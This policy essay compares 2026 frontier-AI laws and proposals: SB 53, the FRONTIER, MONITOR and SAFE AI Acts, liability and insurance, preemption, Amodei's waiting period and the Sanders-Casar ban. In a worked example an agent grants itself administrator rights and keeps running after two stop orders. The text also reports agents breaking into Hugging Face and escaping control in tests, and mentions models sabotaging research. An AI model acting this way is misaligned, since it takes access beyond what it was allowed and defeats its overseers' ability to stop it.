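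The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems that show them, while Stan reports that the bill's summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. Deception is a useful warning sign, but a ban based on it could cover most chatbots on the market, since a model that can bluff at poker can deceive people.

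The bill is much clearer about its pause on "advanced AI", which starts at 10^25 operations. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and the sponsors could have that department publish a list of tests and tell developers in advance whether a planned system would count as superintelligence. The legal duty would then depend on the tests, and the word "superintelligence" would only indicate their purpose. A British private member's bill on "artificial superintelligence systems", described in Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, would face the same difficulty, though such bills rarely become law.

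By contrast, President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in non-statutory documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which comes from an existing statute. It covers any machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set, which includes spam filters.

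The executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" has little direct legal effect. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and scope, though it warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "super intelligence" for models at or near actual superintelligence.

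The order could have more effect through the legislation it calls for. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a statutory definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress adopted the order's broad meaning, a later ban on "superintelligence" that relied on it would outlaw spam filters as well as the systems Sanders and Casar fear. A ban with its own definition would avoid this, because courts generally follow a statute's definition even when it departs from ordinary usage.

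## Laws on disclosure, testing, approval and liability

Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI mostly choose among four instruments. The mildest is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish a safety plan and report incidents. Outside checks bring auditors or government evaluators into the company. Approval rules require the developer to get permission before releasing a model. Liability rules with compulsory insurance make the developer pay for the damage its model does.

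### What each instrument needs from a regulator

Disclosure laws help when only the developer knows about a danger. Other companies can then check their own models for the same fault, and officials can hold a company to any plan it has published. The regulator needs little more than staff to read the reports and lawyers to act on false ones. But disclosure works only if developers look for problems and describe them honestly, and companies that look less carefully will find fewer problems to report.

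An outside check reduces that conflict of interest. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its plan. If the plan requires the company to test before every release whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor asks to see the results. A company with a weak plan can pass the audit every year, so some proposals add an assessment of whether the plan is good enough. If the regulator relies on outside auditors, it has to tell rigorous ones from obliging ones. If it sends its own evaluators, it has to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more.

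Approval matters when a developer knows about a risk and wants to release the model anyway. It is the hardest of these laws for officials to administer, because they need a test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones and enough staff to run it without long delays. Liability is much easier for them, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays for any harm that results. But it depends on whether courts can trace the harm to a model and whether the company can pay.

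Supporters of outside checks disagree about who should do them. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who wrote the Great American AI Act draft, prefer private "independent verification organizations" licensed by the government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls such bodies "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that adequate tests do not exist yet and somebody has to develop them fast. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint that also relies on private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

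Public and private evaluators both lack good tests. Private firms may develop better ones if they compete on quality, but they may also compete on leniency.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company called Alder has $12 billion in yearly revenue and has spent $15 billion on AI development over the past three years. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses it internally for four months, mostly for AI research, and then sells it in the United States and Europe. One night during those four months, an agent running on the model gives itself administrator rights on Alder's computers and keeps running after two commands to stop. Engineers stop it in the morning, before it does any damage.

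California's SB 53 already applies while Alder is training the model. Alder must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how Alder protects the model from theft and how it assesses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine Alder for breaking its plan or for misleading the public about these risks, but not for having a weak plan.

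New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on January 1, 2027, closely resembles SB 53 and adds an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's law goes further by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls the law's main distinguishing feature.

In Europe, Alder has to notify the Commission of the model, test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks and secure the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this, and generally calls for developers to use outside evaluators.

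The July version of the FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements for the plan, set by a federal official, and a yearly audit of whether Alder followed it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Alder is large enough that it would also have to retain a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether Alder's safeguards ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". That is an odd question for safety engineers, because a verifier who expected the model to cure cancer could accept a great deal of risk, and two verifiers who agreed on every technical fact could still disagree. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

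Once Alder starts using the model internally, the laws differ more. Alder must send California a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and reports to the state in writing. The EU's AI Act may not cover the model at all until Alder puts it on the market. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so Alder could let the model do AI research for four months before it needed permission. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators inside the company would test the model before Alder could use it, even internally. For anyone mainly worried about automated AI research, whether a bill requires testing or approval before internal use is probably the most important difference.

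Alder would probably not have to tell California about the runaway agent, because the loss of control injured nobody and the agent did not deceive the company. If the incident qualified, Alder would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. Alder would have to report the incident to the Commerce Department under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which lists "loss of control" without requiring any harm. The Great American AI Act draft did not require harm either, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it left out deception.

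California requires Alder to publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risks when it releases the model, but Alder does not need the state's permission to release it. The European Commission does not approve models in advance either, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model and order its withdrawal. Only the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft would make the release depend on the government.

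| | California and New York | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | Alder | Alder, usually with outside evaluators under a voluntary code | Private verifier | Private verifier | Government evaluators inside Alder |
| Internal use | Published plan, risk summaries to California | Coverage unclear | Published plan, risk reports, verifier's access (July version) | No approval needed | Government tests first |
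| The runaway agent | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report (July version) | Not known | Report likely |
| Release | Transparency report | Documentation and risk assessment | Transparency report (July version) | Government approval | Government tests and standards |
| Who can stop the model | Nobody under these laws | Commission, after release | Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe is imminent (July version) | Regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |

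The penalties differ even more than the duties. California can fine Alder up to $1 million per violation, which is about 44 minutes of the company's revenue. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $360 million in Alder's case. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost about as much as the maximum EU fine. It would also allow fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

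### What the US government does now

While Congress considers these bills, the executive branch relies mostly on agreements with the companies. According to *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator*, by the blogger stephenvantran (2026), CAISI announced in May 2026 that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The president's June order added voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, led by the National Security Agency.

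On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. When it started work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. By the end of January, it must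 write standards for its internal controls and set up an independent committee to review whether it is keeping the accord.

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors would check. This could work well if the auditors point out gaps in the drafts, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped to write. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that the accord also does not define which "key areas" the controls must monitor. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

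The companies have less freedom than "voluntary" suggests, because the same government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* concludes that the White House ultimately decides on releases, through executive orders and export controls. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this. If they are right, critics of the bill should compare it with the present system of unofficial permission, which has no published test or regular way to appeal, rather than with a free market in AI models.

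Formal approval would need a much larger agency. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. If CAISI paid the roughly $400,000 a year that Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, it could employ 37 people and would have almost nothing left for computers. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise says that the testing required by the blueprint it reviewed would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release.

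*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July version of the bill authorised no money or special hiring powers for its new regulator, yet set a 180-day deadline for it to write major rules.

### Whether disclosure and review work

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, but an early dispute shows a benefit and a weakness of published plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that the company's own plan therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The published plan gave the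 Midas Project a commitment to compare with OpenAI's conduct. But because companies write their own plans, they can word them loosely and then argue for the reading that suits them.

Disclosure can also be incomplete. If California's complaint about the July break-ins is right, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, and the rest became known only because an official could demand answers. The law may not have required OpenAI to disclose them all, in which case the omissions are at least partly due to its definition of an incident.

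In October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

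METR could examine evidence that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied only on published reports would have missed this. Even with that access, METR could not establish that the models were aligned, because nobody has a method for doing so. METR's reassurance rests mainly on what the models cannot yet do, so it will weaken as models improve. An approval law that required proof of alignment would therefore block every highly capable model, while one that accepted METR's kind of evidence would have to tolerate considerable uncertainty.

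METR is a nonprofit that publishes its criticisms. A commercial auditor that needs the company's business next year may be less frank. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this incentive can matter. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for about half of several hundred factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

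Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the real level was higher. The economists found in their 2013 paper that the new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and that the factories then polluted less. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the developer hire its own verifier. Congress could instead have the regulator choose the verifier and pay it from a fee on developers. The gain might be smaller for AI than for pollution, because a smoke measurement is much easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a company can control its models, but the change would add little cost.

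Employees can reveal problems that reports and auditors do not. SB 53 protects staff who warn of catastrophic risks, and the Great American AI Act draft would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July version of the FRONTIER Act for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This omission is serious because the law depends on companies describing themselves accurately.

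### When the harm is larger than the company

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, state legislators turned from liability to transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. The SAFE AI draft returns to liability and makes developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious claimant under such a rule because OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

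The effect of a liability law depends on whether it uses negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm its model causes only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Negligence works poorly when nobody knows what reasonable care looks like, because the victim has to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Strict liability removes this requirement and gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of.

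Strict liability can also be too harsh. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and causes $3 billion in harm, but the developer earns only $2 billion because customers and the public get the rest. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withhold the model, even though the model does far more good than harm. This argument is weaker for harm to strangers such as Hugging Face, who did not agree to the risk, and weakest where the developer could have prevented the harm cheaply.

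Both rules fail for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it has. Suppose Alder's model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and extra precautions would halve that chance. The precautions would prevent $5 billion in damage on average, so they are worthwhile for society if they cost less than that. But if Alder has only $50 billion to lose, then under strict liability they would save Alder an average of just $250 million, which is half a percent of $50 billion.

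Negligence works slightly better in this case. If a court would treat the precautions as reasonable care, Alder would avoid all liability by taking them, which is worth $500 million (1% of $50 billion). The economist Steven Shavell described this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A trillion-dollar stock market valuation would not solve it, because most of that value would disappear after the catastrophe, when the victims needed the money.

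The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small accident could have become a catastrophe. If an agent caused $10 million in damage and there was a one in 10,000 chance that the incident would cause $1 trillion, a court would add about $100 million. The developer would pay for the risk while it could still afford to. But a jury would have to estimate that probability, and an estimate of one in 1,000 would make the award ten times as large. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, which is the ratio in this example.

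### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to insure themselves against harm to others. If Alder had to buy $50 billion of cover on top of its own assets, victims could collect up to $100 billion. At a fair price, cover against a 1% risk would cost $500 million a year, and an insurer that recognised Alder's extra precautions would charge half as much. Those precautions would then save Alder another $250 million a year in premiums. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the company. But if the insurer charged every developer the same price, insurance could make Alder less careful, because somebody else would pay for an accident.

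Insurers need to estimate a risk before they can price it. They do this well for car crashes because they have data from millions of claims, but they have no claims from an AI catastrophe. In late 2025 several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Insurers could not cover the very largest losses anyway, since the world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, together had less than $1 trillion in capital. If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, it would in effect ban frontier development and leave insurers to decide when the ban ended.

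The US nuclear industry offers a more practical model. Each plant operator buys commercial insurance that covers far less than the cost of the worst accidents. If one operator has an accident that costs more than its insurance covers, all the others contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. Five AI developers that each promised $10 billion could compensate victims of a $50 billion disaster, but would cover only 5% of a $1 trillion one. This would also give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety. The developers would need permission to share safety information, because antitrust law limits cooperation among competitors.

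Liability and insurance therefore seem well suited to incidents like the July break-ins, and to accidents perhaps a thousand times as costly. They do very little about a permanent loss of control, because no court could make anyone pay afterwards. For that risk, a law has to work before the harm occurs, by requiring either approval or outside checks with real access.

### The dispute over preemption

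Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, divided supporters of AI regulation for much of 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains that the three-year override in the draft act would have left in place general laws and rules on released products, such as companion chatbots, but perhaps not the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it regulated, namely audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk.

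By December the politics had changed. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, supports the draft and wants it to leave room for safeguards in her state. Obernolte, who co-wrote the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is not a formal sponsor of the revised version.

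Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that the strictest state in effect regulates the other 49, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily make a safer version for California. Voters in Texas have no say in what California's legislature decides. Conflicting rules could also waste the time of the few people who understand the models.

Differing state disclosure laws have placed only a small burden on developers so far. California, New York and Illinois all build their laws around transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and a developer can use much of the same paperwork in each. State approval laws would create a much larger burden, because several states could each delay the same model for months, perhaps for incompatible reasons. The case for a single national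 rule is therefore stronger for approval than for disclosure.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with something weaker. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said of the Great American AI Act that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption made it do more harm than good.

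A weak federal law could also limit the federal government. Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill to lawmakers, and it leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

If a federal law delayed its own duties by 18 months, as the SAFE AI draft does, but overrode state laws as soon as the president signed it, developers would have fewer duties during those 18 months than they have now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until a federal duty at least as strong takes effect.

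## Laws that slow or ban development

A company could obey every rule on disclosure, testing and liability and still improve its models faster than anyone learns to control them. Some legislators, researchers and AI executives therefore want laws that govern the pace of development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, reach a specified level of capability. A government could build the means to pace development later, limit the speed of automated AI research, pause the most advanced work, or permanently ban superintelligence.

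| Measure | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the means to slow down | A decision to prepare, without any sign of danger | Nothing, because the tools stay ready for use |
| Speed limit on automated AI research | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | A waiting period runs out, until the next such model |
| Temporary moratorium | The law takes effect, or officials find that danger is close | A set date, or a condition such as finished safety rules |
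| Permanent ban on superintelligence | The law takes effect | Only repeal |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't yet exist. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

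The signatories proposed no pause or speed limit, named no level of capability at which one should begin, and made no commitments for their own companies. This helps explain why so many people signed, since even someone who thinks a runaway loop is unlikely can want the option of slowing one. It also makes the signatures poor evidence of support for any particular restriction. Some signatories wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like AI companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

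The tools would probably include ways to measure AI capabilities, measure the computing power a company uses for research, and check which models its researchers are running. They would cost far less than a slowdown. In the earlier worked example, preparing was the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. By the same reasoning, even people who put the danger at a few percent could support building these tools.

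### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei went further in September. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and their AI companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. On November 30 he followed this with an outline for legislation. It has five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh:

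- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would have access to each company much like that of its employees.
- Companies would wait before using a new model to improve its successors.
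- An agency could block the training or use of models above set levels of capability if their safety and security had not kept up.

Parekh points out that the second and fifth elements together come close to a licence to train. In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they let a company move faster by making its models safer. That advantage depends on tests that can show whether a model is safe, and METR's review of Anthropic suggests that nobody has good enough tests yet.

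The speed limit would be a waiting period for each frontier model with what Amodei calls "significantly greater capabilities". It would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, the company could not use the model to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei chose a delay because he sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. He wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement or understanding, but still let AI companies use models to filter data and speed up the calculations on their chips, as they have for years. With a waiting period, the law does not have to define exactly how much automation is acceptable.

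Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. After training a model that advances the frontier, its staff will wait that long before using the model for capabilities research, though they may use it for safety and security work in the meantime. The company also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei describes these steps as experiments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is much shorter than the period he recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from competition and investors.

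Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if an independent body decides when each limit rises, but Parekh found no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in the proposal.

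### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait delays a company's research by much less than 60 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research one and a half times as fast as the last. During the wait, the researchers work two-thirds as fast as they would with the new model, so in 60 days they do 40 days' worth of research. The next model then takes 140 days instead of 120.

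The same wait has more effect on a faster loop. If the next model would take only 40 days without the wait, but researchers need 60 days to build it with the old model, the wait adds half to the development time instead of a sixth. This supports Amodei's comparison of the waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, since the rule has little effect while progress is slow and a larger one as progress accelerates.

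Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the effect grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of almost six months. The agency in his outline could set a wait that long, but the initial 60 to 90 days would fall well short of his goal. The model describes a process that nobody has observed, so the comparison between waiting periods is probably more reliable than either estimate of the delay.

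The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's 14-day wait far too short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic loses control, and no progress during each wait. Under these assumptions, the 14-day waits would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should accept any delay, whatever its rivals do, and sides with those who want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

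A company that stopped alone, even permanently, would directly delay the frontier only by roughly the length of its lead. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Any larger effect would have to come from the company's example persuading a government or the other companies to act. Amodei relies on the power of example, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence by competing at the front.

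### Proposals for the United States alone

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing US companies without waiting for other countries. They thought the government could start the slowdown with almost no preparation, though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective. They described the ideas as tentative and said they had spent less than a week on them.

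The simplest option is a moratorium on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run finished models for customers. The moratorium would end once a less drastic rule was ready to replace it.

Under the second option, a company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. Few companies would want to publish their best ideas for making models more capable, so auditors would not have to decide which experiments count as safety research. The limit would weaken as companies bought more chips. If a company now uses half its computing power for research and its total triples every year, in about two years 5% of the total will equal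 the amount it now uses for research. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

The third option is a stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. In the example above, each new model would take about 200 days instead of 120. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. Lifland and colleagues would choose this option or the second, but not both.

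The last option is to limit risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, keeping existential risk below 1% a month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would still expose people to a total risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if officials run it well, since it rewards a company for choosing a safer method even when that method is less efficient. But they recognise that the estimates are subjective, which makes the system easy for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

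Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act before Congress would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit would delay a dangerous capability but not forbid it. To catch a fast feedback loop in time, officials would have to measure growth over short periods, where measurement errors are largest.

California's December 2026 proposals aim for a moratorium on self-improving AI. A complete moratorium would be hard to define because self-improvement is a matter of degree. SB 27's waiting period and its cap on the share of computing used for frontier research are easier to apply, but the cap would still let the amount of computing for that research grow as a company adds chips. A state has less power than Congress to stop a company from moving the research elsewhere.

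### The Sanders-Casar ban

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and place a moratorium on models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Stan reports that the moratorium would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, it would also have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

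Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. For companies, the sponsors proposed a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders' office compares the penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Penalties this severe could deter even a company that expected enormous profits from superintelligence. They could also discourage an employee who had already taken part from reporting the work, unless prosecutors offered immunity.

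When the moratorium ends depends more on politics than on safety. A president who opposed it could end it sooner by filling the department quickly and approving weak rules, while senators who supported it could prolong it by refusing to confirm officials. For example, the Senate did not confirm a director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until July 2013, three years after Congress created the agency. Politicians would have less influence over the timing if the bill ended the moratorium on a set date unless Congress renewed it, or tied its end to particular safety tests.

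Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump opposes such limits and could veto the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

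Amodei opposes even a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Sanders and Casar would have the State Department seek agreements to ban superintelligence abroad. They would not delay the American ban until those agreements were reached, and Casar said some people in the industry object to this. Lifland and colleagues think a slowdown only in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal.

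### Whether people would use the time well

Extra time reduces the danger only if people use it to make AI safer. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because models at the time could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. Researchers can now study those behaviours directly.

During its own slowdown, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to security, alignment and safeguards, and began moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A short delay suits security work because engineers can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. Nobody has a comparable check for alignment, so another six weeks may not bring researchers much closer to knowing what a model would do if it could escape control.

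A waiting period does not by itself require any of this work. A company could leave the new model unused for 60 days while everyone continued capabilities research with the old one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would allow the company to use a new model only for safety testing during the wait, which would give testers a fixed minimum of time. The requirement to spend 25% of computing power on safety research goes further, because it would apply all year round. Governments could use the delay to write rules and hire staff. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* also mentions better security for biology laboratories, which would help even if alignment research made no progress.

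### Stockpiled chips and ideas

Progress could jump when a moratorium ends, because companies can keep buying chips and developing new methods while they are banned from training larger models. People in the field call this stockpile an overhang. If computing power for training would otherwise triple every year, companies could train their first model after a two-year moratorium with nine times as much as their last. Without the moratorium, they would have built intermediate models and learned from the faults of each one. A single large step is more dangerous if a fault becomes visible only when the model is already powerful.

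The delay still has some value despite the overhang, because researchers would have had two more years to study existing models even if companies caught up completely on the first day after it ended. The overhang is mainly a reason to lift a moratorium in stages, with a limit on how far each new model may exceed the last.

A waiting period on internal use creates much less of an overhang, because companies keep training and testing models. For this reason, Wang's proposal allows training to continue during the wait. She also worries that companies would submit fewer intermediate versions of their models for testing if the wait blocked further training.

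### Secret use inside a company

The public would notice a model released during a moratorium on releases, but outsiders could easily miss a breach of a waiting period, because researchers would be using the model on the company's own computers. A speed limit therefore needs something like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's outline. They should report to an agency that can fine the company or block its training runs because, as Karpf warns in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), evaluators would have little effect without government penalties.

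In Wang's design, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a model's exact weights, each time it saved a version for testing. The company could use that version more widely only after the required number of days. If researchers were running a model whose fingerprint was too recent or missing, the auditor would know they had broken the rule. The auditor would still need access to the company's computers to see which models were running. A secret research project large enough to matter would use many chips, so records of computing power could help expose it.

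A company could also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. Wang would compare each version with the last model that had completed its wait, so that small steps add up. Research that improves both safety and capability is harder to handle. Training on human feedback began as alignment research and also made chatbots far more useful, so a company could honestly describe similar work as safety research. Publishing the results would reduce the advantage of misusing that label but would also give them to every competitor, including foreign ones.

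### Delayed medical benefits

The number of deaths from delayed cures depends mainly on how long a measure lasts. If general AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, as assumed earlier, about 0.7% of people would die because of a year's delay. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay, in which about 0.25% would die. The wait would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.25 percentage points. The actual number of deaths from the delay would be smaller, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and new treatments would still need trials.

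The harm from a permanent ban grows every year, while the risk it prevents has an upper limit. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end all deaths, after about 14 years a ban would have caused more deaths than it prevented. A supporter could answer that the risk is much higher, that less capable AI can find most of the cures, or that the loss of all future generations matters more than this calculation allows. These positions are reasonable, but the case for a short delay doesn't establish any of them. Amodei, who survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, wants to slow AI development but rejects a ban.

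### Whether limits entrench the leading companies

Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A moratorium on training would benefit the leader because it comes close to keeping companies in their current order. The company with the best model could go on selling it while its rivals could not build a better one.

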